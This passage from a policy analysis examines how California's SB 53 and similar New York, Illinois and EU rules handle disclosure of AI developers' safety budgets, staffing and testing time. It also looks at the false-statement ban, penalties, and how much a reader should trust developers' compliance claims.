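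OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and some observers suspected that its new request was self-interested. Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often couldn't. Kimura also has a commercial interest, since AI Squared specialises in AI control systems. He accepted that the protections might also be necessary.

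The suspicion is plausible because OpenAI was already paying for much of what it wanted the law to require. A new duty would cost it relatively little, while a rival without such monitoring would have to build it. How much this would hurt small companies depends on the amendment's wording. If it applied only to large frontier developers, start-ups below the act's revenue threshold would be exempt, and the burden would fall on companies such as Google and Meta.

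The proposal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, concerns monitoring and security, not the definition of a reportable incident. Unless the Legislature also changed that definition, a developer could detect another attack like the one on Hugging Face and still conclude that it had nothing to report to Cal OES.

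## Missing information on budgets, staff, computing power and schedules

A developer can complete all four SB 53 filings without disclosing how much it spends on safety, how many people work on it, how much computing power they get or how long they had to test a model. Companies sometimes volunteer such facts, but an outsider comparing two developers, or one developer from one year to the next, usually needs figures the act doesn't require.

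### Eight facts the filings can leave out

The table sets eight resource facts against the required contents of the filings, as they appear in the text that AGORA reproduces.

| Resource fact | Required in any filing? | Closest thing the developer must provide | Where it might appear by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | No | Description of internal governance, in the framework | Framework or company announcement |
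| Number of safety staff | No | The same description | Framework or system card |
| Safety staff who left or changed teams | No | None | Company statement |
| Safety's share of computing power | No | None | Company announcement |
| Planned testing time | No | Description of how the developer reviews a model before deployment | Framework |
| Actual testing time | No | Summary of assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | System card, or the evaluators' own report |
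| Requests for staff, time or computing power that managers refused | No | None | Incident report, if a refusal contributed to the incident |
| Changes to a planned release date | No | The final release date | Announcement of a delay |

Computing power determines which companies SB 53 covers, but no filing has to state how much a developer used to train or test a model.

Disclosing information about resources can become compulsory if a developer promises to do so in its own framework. The act also encourages developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". If most companies began publishing testing times, one that didn't would stand out, but it would still be complying with the law.

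Spending, headcount and testing time would show what a developer gave to safety. Refused requests for resources and postponed launches would be more useful, because they come closer to showing why it didn't give more or what it gave up for safety. But a company has little reason to disclose that it turned down a request for more testing time.

The figures that companies do volunteer are hard to combine. OpenAI has given the hours that testers spent attacking one safeguard and the extra computing power it needed to monitor its most capable training runs. SecureBio's dates give calendar time for one group of outside testers. These figures can't be added together to find the share of OpenAI's resources that goes to safety.

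### Two developers, one summary

Suppose developers A and B release similar models on the same day. A assigns 200 safety staff to its release for six weeks, and B assigns 40 for one week. If everyone works on the release full time, A puts in 1,200 person-weeks and B puts in 40, so A does thirty times as much work.

Both companies have frameworks that promise to test for catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and have a committee review the results. Neither promises a minimum amount of staff or time. A could publish this summary:

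> We assessed the model under our framework for risks from weapons development, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. We used automated evaluations and expert red-teaming. The model reached our threshold for cybersecurity but not for the other risks, and we applied the safeguards our framework requires. Two outside organisations tested the model before release. Our safety committee reviewed the findings and approved deployment.

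B could publish this one:

> Before release, we evaluated the model against every threshold in our framework, covering weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. Our methods included automated tests and red-teaming by specialists. The model met only the cybersecurity threshold, so we applied the corresponding safeguards. Two external evaluators took part in testing. The safety committee reviewed the results and approved the launch.

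Both summaries cover the four matters that a large developer must address, and both could be true. A's outside evaluators might have had a month with the model while B's had two days, but B could argue that giving the number of evaluators is enough.

Less testing could even make B look safer. Suppose both models can carry out a serious cyberattack, but only after testers spend three weeks building software tools for them. A discovers this and reports that its model reached the cybersecurity threshold. B stops after a week and truthfully reports that it found no such ability in its tests.

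A has an incentive to publish its staffing and testing time, and doing so might make readers suspicious of B's silence. But B could reply that it keeps staffing confidential or, often fairly, that A counted people whom B wouldn't call safety staff.

### What the numbers would measure

Companies don't agree on what counts as safety work. A company with 1,000 technical staff might have 60 who work only on catastrophic risk, 90 who train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, 150 who protect networks and model weights, and 100 who deal with fraud and other everyday misuse. It could report a safety staff of 60 (6%) or 400 (40%) and defend either number. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would favor the lower one. But training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to escape control and also makes it a better product, so it's unclear how much of that training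 to count as safety.

Outsiders run into the same problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) estimated safety's share of what each company publishes and tracked it over time. OpenAI did better than its reputation suggests, but the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did. The sources also differed. For Google DeepMind, the analysis used an index of papers, which probably reflects how researchers spend their time better than posts on a company's website do. OpenAI also seemed choosier than Anthropic about what it posted. According to the analysis, the measurement is accurate, but its connection to the quantity of real interest is dubious.

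Release testing often produces no research paper, so publication shares would leave out much of the work in the example of A and B. A company that stopped publishing its safety research would also score worse on this measure, even if it was doing more of that research.

Total computing power is also uncertain, though it looks easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* presents estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. These combine research, training and inference (running models for users), so they could supply the total needed to calculate safety's share, but not the amount used for safety. According to the *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch tries to exclude computing for Google's and Meta's core businesses, such as recommending advertisements, but isn't sure how much of Google DeepMind's computing supports Google's core business.

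Even an accurate figure for safety's share of computing power can mislead. If safety work uses 2 of a company's 10 units of computing power one year and 4 of its 40 the next, its share falls from 20% to 10% while the amount doubles. Whether that is a cut depends on whether the need for safety work grows with the company's total computing power. Monitoring every training run would take more computing power as the runs grew, but running a fixed set of tests on a finished model might not.

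These figures also measure effort rather than results, and a developer can spend heavily on tests that miss the danger. B's 40 people might be experienced specialists with automated tests they built over several years. A's 200 might be new to the work, or A might need them because its model is more dangerous. If the staffing and testing times were public, people would have reason to question B, but the numbers alone wouldn't prove that it had been careless.

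Refused requests are weak evidence for a different reason. Staff may stop asking if they expect a refusal, so an absence of refusals could mean that managers are generous or that they have discouraged staff from asking. Staff may also ask for twice what they need if they expect managers to halve their budget. Delayed launches are hard to interpret too, because they have many causes, including bugs and chip shortages.

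Comparing one developer's figures over time would avoid much of the trouble over definitions. Even a rough definition of safety staff would work, as long as the developer kept using it.

### Redactions and the case for privacy

Resource figures are missing from published SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports mainly for reasons other than redaction. The law lets developers redact these documents, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the original for five years. This gives them a reason to leave sensitive figures out from the start.

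B has less to explain if it leaves a fact out than if it includes and redacts it. Suppose B writes that outside evaluators had the model for a certain number of days, then blacks out the number as a trade secret. Readers learn that B has the figure and considers it sensitive. B must also describe and justify the redaction and keep the figure for five years, so an investigator with the power to demand documents could later find it. If B never mentions the testing period, the rule requires none of this.

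The act doesn't require a developer to get an official's approval for a redaction or to send the state the original text, so people outside the company may know the missing text only from its description.

Companies have good reasons to keep some resource data private. If a rival learned that a company had moved 100 engineers onto biological safeguards, it might guess what the next model could do. An attacker would benefit from knowing how few people watch for intrusions at weekends. A list of safety teams and their sizes would help recruiters poach staff. These concerns are weaker for a total headcount, which outsiders can often estimate from professional networking profiles, or for the length of a test that ended months ago.

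Requiring companies to publish these figures might also change their behavior for the worse. A company that had to publish its safety headcount could relabel existing employees as safety staff without changing their jobs. If it had to disclose refused requests, managers might discourage staff from putting requests in writing, which would leave less evidence for later investigations. A company might also extend testing from two weeks to four to look careful, while testers spent half that time waiting.

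John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". This is a strong objection to requiring a minimum of, say, 50 safety staff, which could be obsolete within a year as AI takes over more of the testing. It applies less to requiring developers to disclose how long testing took, since that wouldn't tell them how to test.

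Secrecy concerns don't justify leaving all this information out of the filings. SB 53 already allows redactions in public documents and has a confidential channel to Cal OES, and the Legislature could have used either for resource data. The risk that companies would manipulate the numbers is harder to avoid, which is a reason to require a few facts that are difficult to relabel, such as the dates on which outside evaluators gained and lost access.

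### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Illinois statute, describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the notable exception of Illinois's audit requirement. A duty to publish safety budgets would differ greatly from that common model.

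New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to requiring more detail in the documents themselves. California requires a large developer to describe only how it "approaches" matters such as the use of outside evaluators, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. A regulator could reasonably expect a detailed description to include how long evaluators usually get with a model. But a company could also write several pages about how it chooses evaluators without saying how long they get. How much companies disclose may depend largely on the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law.

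New York also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Officials would learn of incidents sooner, but companies would have less time to find out whether a shortage of staff or monitoring contributed.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It requires developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

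A compliance audit can be no stricter than the commitments it checks. In the earlier example, A and B could both pass, since neither committed in its framework to a particular number of staff or weeks. If B had committed to "adequate" staffing, an auditor would at least have to judge whether 40 people were enough.

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws have effectively created a national compliance standard, because the developers operate nationwide, including in all three states. Companies therefore don't have to produce three incompatible sets of documents. But information that the standard doesn't require will probably go undisclosed throughout the United States unless a company volunteers it or another law requires it.

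### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes much further on resources. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code commit to following it. Its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, covers only the most advanced models.

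Measure 8.2 of the code requires a company's management bodies to oversee the resources given to those responsible for managing severe risks. These resources include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, and they must be appropriate to the risks.

The company must also send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the access and other resources that internal and independent evaluators received. An appendix lists what evaluators need, including time to design, run and analyse their tests, enough staff, and enough computing power to repeat experiments. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

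| Resource fact | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Spending on safety | Management oversight of funding; a description of the resources for evaluation, which should include computing and engineering budgets |
| Number of safety staff | Adequate staffing for evaluations, described to the AI Office |
| Staff turnover | Nothing specific |
| Computing power | Adequate computing budgets for evaluations, but no share of the company's total |
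| Testing time | Adequate time, with 20 business days as an example, described to the AI Office |
| Refused requests | Nothing specific, though the company must keep track of key risk decisions and provide them on request |
| Changes to release dates | Nothing specific, though the company must explain how it decided to proceed |

Under this code, A's six weeks would count as 30 business days and B's one week as five. B would have to describe its testing period to the AI Office and would need a good reason for testing for only a quarter of the suggested time. It might have one, because the code allows for differences in risk and method and exempts some models that are no riskier than an earlier one.

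SecureBio had less time with GPT-6.2 Astra than the 20 days in the code's example. It delivered its final report on its fifteenth weekday with the model, and it had the launch candidates for only the last six. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the code, because 20 days isn't a fixed minimum and SecureBio may have had most of its tests ready. But an official who saw those dates would have good grounds to ask whether the time was adequate.

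The code also tries to prevent hurried tests from making a model look safe. It requires that evaluators have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could produce "artificially lowered capability estimates". In the example of the hidden cyber ability, the AI Office could ask B whether its testers had time to build the necessary tools.

Outside evaluators may describe their resources directly to the AI Office instead of leaving this to the developer. Officials then get an account from the evaluators themselves, although those who hope for more work from the company may hesitate to complain about having too little time.

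The public gets much less than the AI Office, which receives the model report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. In Europe, the public summaries from A and B could therefore still look the same, even though the descriptions in their reports to the AI Office would differ.

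CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". But companies don't have to sign the code and can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules on these models, including by requesting information, on 2 August 2026. The code asks companies to describe resources but doesn't always require figures, so its value depends partly on whether officials follow up on vague answers.

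### What investors learned from Anthropic's prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose a great deal about their finances. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its share prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. On the cover, Anthropic explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with the responsible development of advanced AI. This is close to a legal duty to weigh safety against profit, but it doesn't by itself require the company to publish what resources it gives to each.

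US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose, so the total can include both safety research and work on more capable models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines Anthropic's prospectus closely and lists ten main takeaways, none of which is a figure for safety spending. This weakly suggests that Anthropic didn't report one separately, since a commentator so interested in safety would probably have highlighted it.

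Company-wide figures still give some background to a trade-off. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June. A company with that much money would find it hard to blame a small safety team on a lack of funds. Computing power may be a tighter limit. Anthropic has agreed to years of minimum payments for computing capacity, however much it uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. Managers may therefore feel pressure to use the capacity for work that brings in revenue.

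Readers of the prospectus disagreed even about the size of the computing commitments. Fried quoted an investor's figure of $637 billion, while Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Contracts that Anthropic can cancel might explain part of the gap. For example, it could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If analysts differ this much on contractual payments, they would probably differ at least as much, in proportion, on what counts as safety spending.

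The prospectus also gives a rough idea of what stricter enforcement might cost. According to Fried, Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who used its models in violation of its policies or terms of service. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. If the same share applied to that quarter, those customers would account for about $840 million to $1.2 billion. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose anything comparable.

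This figure doesn't show that Anthropic tolerated dangerous use to protect its income. Some outside experts believe much of the revenue came from distillation, in which a customer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. Distillation may harm Anthropic's business more than it endangers the public, and Anthropic may have identified some violations only after the customers had paid. To show a trade-off, an outsider would need evidence that the company knew about a dangerous use and let it continue because of the money.

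A company also writes its prospectus for a different audience from its safety filings. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If so, Anthropic had a reason to make its safety effort look inexpensive to investors, whereas a developer writing for a safety regulator has a reason to make it look substantial.

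## The ban on false statements and the weight it gives a filing

SB 53 lets a developer leave out most figures about its safety resources, but it forbids some false statements. That ban is a reason to trust a filing more than an ordinary press release. How much more depends on which statements the ban covers, what penalty the developer could face for violating it, and how likely anyone is to catch a violation.

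### Which statements the ban covers

Subdivision (e) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars every frontier developer, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how much catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

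The act doesn't define "statement" or limit the word to required documents. The ban therefore applies to blog posts, interviews, comments to reporters and the confidential summaries that developers send to Cal OES. During the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, OpenAI made a statement covered by the ban when it told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

Only the developer can violate the ban. A chief executive who describes the company's safeguards in an interview presumably speaks for the developer, but it is less clear whether a researcher posting from a personal account does. An outside testing organisation wouldn't violate the ban by exaggerating its own work, though a developer that repeated the exaggeration knowing it was false probably would.

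The limits on subject matter are more important for safety resource trade-offs, because a false claim about staff, money or time breaks the rule only if it concerns catastrophic risk, the management of that risk or compliance with the framework. The statements in this table are hypothetical.

| What the developer says | The truth | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Forty people work on biological weapons risk" | 15 do | Yes, because the claim concerns the management of catastrophic risk |
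| "We ran every test our framework requires" | It skipped two | Yes, because the claim concerns compliance with the framework |
| "A fifth of our computing power goes to safety" | A tenth does | Unclear; it depends on whether "safety" here includes work on catastrophic risk |
| "We doubled the team that fights online fraud" | The team shrank | Almost certainly not, because everyday fraud is not a catastrophic risk |
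| "We chose the launch date for technical reasons" | A rival's launch decided it | Probably not, unless the developer was explaining how it managed catastrophic risk |
| Nothing about its testing budget | It halved the budget | No, because the developer made no statement |

The false explanation of the launch date is the most troubling of these. A reader looking for a trade-off needs to know why a developer spent as much time on safety work as it did, and a developer could lie about its reasons without clearly breaking SB 53.

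A false statement also has to be material, another term the act leaves undefined. A court might borrow from securities law, in which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If a developer said that outside evaluators had 20 days with a model, hardly anyone would think differently of the testing on learning that they had 19, but many people would on learning that they had five.

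It is less clear whose view of what matters should count. A customer choosing a chatbot may not care how long the evaluators had, but a state official assessing the risk of a cyberattack would. Under the text in AGORA, courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing the government and the public. A court would therefore have good reason to consider what matters to an official as well as to a customer.

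### Silence and half-truths

A developer doesn't make a false statement by saying nothing about a cut to its safety budget. Omitting information violates SB 53 only where the act requires the developer to publish it. For example, a large developer that left its test results out of a transparency report would violate the separate requirement to publish a compliant document. No filing has to include the safety budget, so leaving it out violates neither rule.

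A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main federal rule against misleading statements to investors, but that leaving out facts can violate it if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. California courts don't have to read SB 53 the same way, but its wording fits this distinction between silence and half-truths well.

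Developer B from the earlier example tested its model for one week and gave two outside evaluators two days each. B wrote that "two external evaluators took part in testing." That is true, and a court might not find it misleading, since B didn't say that the evaluators had finished. If B had written that they "thoroughly assessed" the model, it would have a hard time defending the claim, because each evaluator had only two days.

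B also reported that its model had reached only the cybersecurity threshold. Suppose B's engineers had warned that testing for biological risks would take three weeks, but B stopped after one. The report would be literally accurate, because the tests B ran found nothing. But readers would probably take it as evidence that the model couldn't help someone make a biological weapon, and B would have known that its tests were too short to show that. The state would have a good argument that B had misled its readers.

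Claims that resources are "adequate" or "sufficient" are harder to judge because they are partly opinions. According to Stelling and colleagues, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that they scored gave its Responsible Scaling Officer the duty of overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry out the policy. If a company said it had met such a duty, a critic who thought the team too small couldn't prove the statement false just by disagreeing.

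Securities law offers one approach to this problem. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share prospectus can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Under a similar approach to SB 53, an executive's claim that resources were sufficient could count as misleading if the head of the safety team had already written that they weren't. Without that message, an outsider would have little evidence against the claim.

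### Good faith and reasonableness

The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believes that monitoring is complete, but never asked the engineers, may have acted in good faith without being reasonable. An executive who knows the claim is false can't rely on the exception, even if the claim would have sounded plausible to someone else.

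The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exception among the late amendments that lawmakers made to address opposition. The exception makes sense because tests of AI models can miss abilities that later become obvious, and a developer that honestly reported its results shouldn't face a penalty because better tests produced a different answer. Without some protection, developers would be safest saying nothing about uncertain risks.

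In a large company, the people who write a filing may not know what the engineers know. The leaders of OpenAI's outage response in July, for example, apparently hadn't heard what colleagues knew about the agents' message board. If the people writing a public statement were equally uninformed, they could write something false while believing it was true. The act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

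The outcome would then depend largely on whether the statement was reasonable, and a court would presumably consider how carefully the company had checked it. A developer that asked the responsible team and kept a record of its answer would be in a stronger position than one that copied a sentence from last year's report. The exception could therefore encourage companies to check their claims. The text of a filing alone will rarely settle a case, because the evidence of good faith is in emails, drafts and test records.

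In California, a party that relies on a statutory exception usually has to prove that it applies. If courts follow that practice here, the state would have to prove that a statement was materially false or misleading, and the developer would then have to prove that the statement was sincere and reasonable. That would help the state considerably, since the developer holds most of the records.

### A penalty of up to $1 million

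A large developer that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the act creates no private right of action, so a customer, a competitor or an injured person can't sue under SB 53 for a developer's failure to comply.

SB 53's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the law sets no penalty for those that break it.

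The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, isn't much even for the smallest company that counts as large. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in that amount in less than 18 hours. Anthropic, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, took in that amount about every eight minutes.

Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee also notes that the version of New York's RAISE Act then awaiting the governor's decision allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

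The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the committee that even a $1 million fine was excessive for "a possible paperwork error." They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before a company faced a penalty. Their complaint is stronger for missed deadlines than for false statements. A trivial mistake in a statement isn't material, an honest and reasonable one is exempt, and a judge can set a low penalty for other false statements. A 60-day correction period would also let a company lie at launch, when the claim matters most, and withdraw the claim without penalty once someone noticed.

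The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the act doesn't explain. Suppose a developer falsely writes in its framework that it monitors all internal use of its models, repeats the sentence in five system cards and two blog posts, and leaves all eight documents online for 100 days. A court could count one false claim, eight publications or 800 days of publication, for a maximum of $1 million, $8 million or $800 million. Stelling and colleagues similarly write that what constitutes a violation of a framework "remains legally unclear".

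California courts applying other laws have sometimes counted misleading communications as separate violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties at only $1,250 per violation, because the courts had counted a very large number of communications. A frontier developer couldn't be sure that a judge would treat its false sentence as a single violation, and that uncertainty may deter it more than the $1 million figure does.

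A false statement can also break other laws. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, including those under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The UCL might allow the state to act against a smaller developer that SB 53's penalty section doesn't reach. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* already invokes the UCL against OpenAI over safety assurances that the state calls misleading.

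The UCL has its own weaknesses. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to describe their training data and that the state would probably have to enforce through the UCL. It notes that UCL penalties are at most $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the violation, and they can obtain only restitution or a court order to change the conduct. Someone who read a misleading system card and felt less safe after learning the truth, but lost no money, could not sue under the UCL.

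For comparison, Shen and colleagues report that companies that break the transparency provisions of the EU's AI Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that would be $15 million, while $1 million is 0.2% of its revenue.

A developer that lies risks more than the penalty. If the state sued, the developer would have to pay lawyers and hand over internal documents, and might lose customers and staff who had believed it. A company that sells to banks or governments could lose far more than $1 million from one cancelled contract. But these consequences, like the penalty, arise only if someone discovers that the statement was false.

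### How securities filings differ

Companies publicly traded in the United States face much stronger rules when they report to investors. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must each sign an unsworn certification that, to their knowledge, the company's annual and quarterly reports contain no materially untrue or misleading statement. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to sign a framework or a transparency report.

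| | SB 53 filing | Annual report of a US listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for it | The company | The company, and two senior officers personally |
| Independent check | None required | An outside auditor examines the financial statements |
| Highest penalty for an individual | None under SB 53 | $5 million and 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false report |
| Who can go to court over false statements | The Attorney General | The Securities and Exchange Commission, federal prosecutors and, in many cases, investors |

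If a share prospectus contains a material falsehood, investors who bought the shares can also generally recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore had a stronger legal reason to be accurate in its October prospectus than in its system cards, at least on facts that matter to investors.

An executive who must personally sign a statement is likely to ask subordinates to confirm the parts they know about, and those subordinates may ask their own staff. Each request gives someone a chance to say that a number is wrong. A company can run the same process for a system card, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

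Certification wouldn't supply missing information, since an officer could truthfully certify a transparency report that contained no staffing figures. It also wouldn't guarantee accuracy, since companies have issued false financial statements despite the threat of prison. Securities law protects investors, so it might not treat a cut in safety work as material if the cut endangers the public without affecting the share price.

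Some of these protections apply to AI safety claims. Investors in a publicly traded developer could sue over a lie in a system card if the share price fell when the truth came out. They would have to show, among other things, that the company had deceived them knowingly or recklessly. That is hard to prove, but such a case could involve far more money than a penalty under SB 53.

### Admissible is not the same as true

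Lawyers and ordinary readers mean different things when they call a document good evidence. A lawyer's first concern is whether a court will admit it. A developer's own filing is usually easy to admit when someone uses it against the developer.

The main obstacle to using most documents as evidence is the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court when they are offered to prove that their contents are true. Section 1220 of California's Evidence Code makes an exception for a party's own statement when an opponent offers it against that party. Section 1222 extends this to statements by people whom the party authorised to speak on the subject, such as a company's official spokesperson. If OpenAI had written that it skipped a test, the state could use that statement to prove that OpenAI skipped the test.

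In a case under the false-statement rule, the state wouldn't need these exceptions. It would offer the filing to show that the developer made the claim, not that the claim was true, so the hearsay rule wouldn't apply.

Section 1220, the hearsay exception for a party's own statements, covers only statements offered against that party. A developer couldn't use it to introduce its own system card as proof that it had tested a model thoroughly. It would have to call a witness, produce the test records or find another exception. The exception is limited this way because people may lie to help themselves, but they have little basis to object when an opponent quotes them.

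An internal message may explain a trade-off better than the polished filing does, but it can be harder to use in court. Suppose a junior engineer wrote to a colleague, "We stopped testing early to make the launch date." Federal courts generally admit an employee's statement about matters within the scope of the job. California's rule is narrower and usually requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company. The state might still get the message admitted another way, perhaps as a business record, or call the engineer to testify.

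Admitting a filing into evidence doesn't settle whether its contents are true, which a judge or jury still has to decide. Readers outside a courtroom have to make the same judgment, but they don't need to follow the rules of evidence. They can doubt an admissible filing and give weight to a journalist's anonymous source that a court would exclude.

### How far a claim should change a reader's mind

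The likelihood ratio is one way to measure the strength of a claim. It is how much more likely someone is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a developer states that it complied with its framework, and a reader initially thinks compliance is as likely as not. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often developers make false compliance claims.

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 complied with their frameworks and 100 didn't. Without a ban on false statements, 95 of the compliant developers say that they complied, and so do 60 of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6. Of the 155 developers that claim compliance, 95 are telling the truth, so the claim should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of compliance from 50% to 61%.

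If the ban deters half of the false claims, only 30 of the non-compliant developers make one. The ratio rises to about 3.2, which makes a claim twice as strong. But 30 of the 125 claims are still false, so the reader should be 76% confident that a given claim is true.

How much confidence the claim justifies also depends on what the reader already believed.

| Probability of compliance before the claim | After the claim, without the ban | After the claim, with the ban |
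|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 50% | 61% | 76% |
| 80% | 86% | 93% |

Even when a company would risk a penalty for falsely claiming that it followed its framework, a reader with good reason to distrust the company should still think it probably broke the framework. If the company has a good record, the same claim makes a fairly confident reader more confident.

Repeating a claim adds less evidence than an independent test would. A company willing to make a statement in one system card would probably be willing to copy it into four more, so a reader who sees it in all five can't multiply five ratios of 1.6 together and conclude that the claim is 91% likely to be true.

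Assuming that the ban halves the number of false claims may overstate its effect. Shen and colleagues warn of an "enforcement gap" between what a law requires companies to disclose and the means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate. Their example is nutrition labels on American food, which many advocates have treated as a model for AI transparency. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled products and found that 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up verifying labels this way, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

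Food labels are an imperfect comparison. Vitamins break down in storage and vary between batches, so many of those labels were probably wrong without being lies. There are also hundreds of thousands of labelling claims, while only a few companies have to publish frontier AI frameworks, which journalists and researchers read closely. But food labels are easier to check, because a laboratory can buy a box of cereal and measure its vitamins. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether a developer's internal monitoring system was running in a given month.

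Shen and colleagues propose three conditions for enforcing transparency rules. A law should name a main enforcement agency, the agency should have enough resources, and penalties should be in proportion to the violation. SB 53 meets the first condition, because only the Attorney General can seek its penalties. Those penalties vary with the severity of the violation but have a low cap. The act doesn't set aside money to check developers' claims, and Shen and colleagues think state government has little expertise in AI.

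The calculation is different for an undisclosed budget cut. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a developer halved its safety testing budget, and the framework contains no commitment about money. The developer can truthfully claim compliance whether or not it made the cut. If it would make the claim with a probability of 0.95 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who gave the cut a 50% chance before seeing the claim should still give it 50%.

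A tougher penalty for false statements wouldn't help, because the claim of compliance would be true. In practice the ratio might differ slightly from 1, because a developer that halved its testing budget might be a little more likely to miss a commitment, publish fewer results or write less about its methods. But all of these have other possible causes, so a reader should change their mind only a little.

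Admissions that embarrass a company can be much stronger evidence than its assurances. Suppose a developer that skipped a test has a 30% chance of admitting it, and one that ran the test has a 1% chance of falsely saying it didn't. These numbers are also illustrative, but they make an admission 30 times as likely from a developer that skipped the test. A reader who started at 50% should then be 97% confident that the developer skipped it. The false-statement rule has little to do with this, because companies rarely have a motive to invent failures. Readers should therefore usually give more weight to the admissions in a system card than to its assurances.

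### Does the ban reward vagueness?

Critics of mandatory disclosure have good reason to worry that a penalty for false statements could encourage companies to write vague ones. A developer that writes "forty specialists tested this model for six weeks" has made two claims that an investigator could disprove, while one that writes "our experts conducted appropriate testing" has made almost none. If both face the same rule, the developer that gave more information has taken the greater legal risk.

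Shen and colleagues see a similar danger in AB 2013. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted works gives copyright holders material for a lawsuit, so it may decide that disobeying the transparency law would cost less than obeying it. SB 53 could create the same incentive, since a detailed account of weak safeguards would help anyone suing over an accident.

The ban improves the evidence only if it discourages a larger share of false claims than of true ones, and it may silence honest companies as well as dishonest ones. In the earlier example, suppose it halves the number of compliance claims from both groups, from 95 to about 48 among compliant developers and from 60 to 30 among the others. The likelihood ratio stays at about 1.6, so each claim is as weak as before, and readers are worse off because they have fewer claims to consider.

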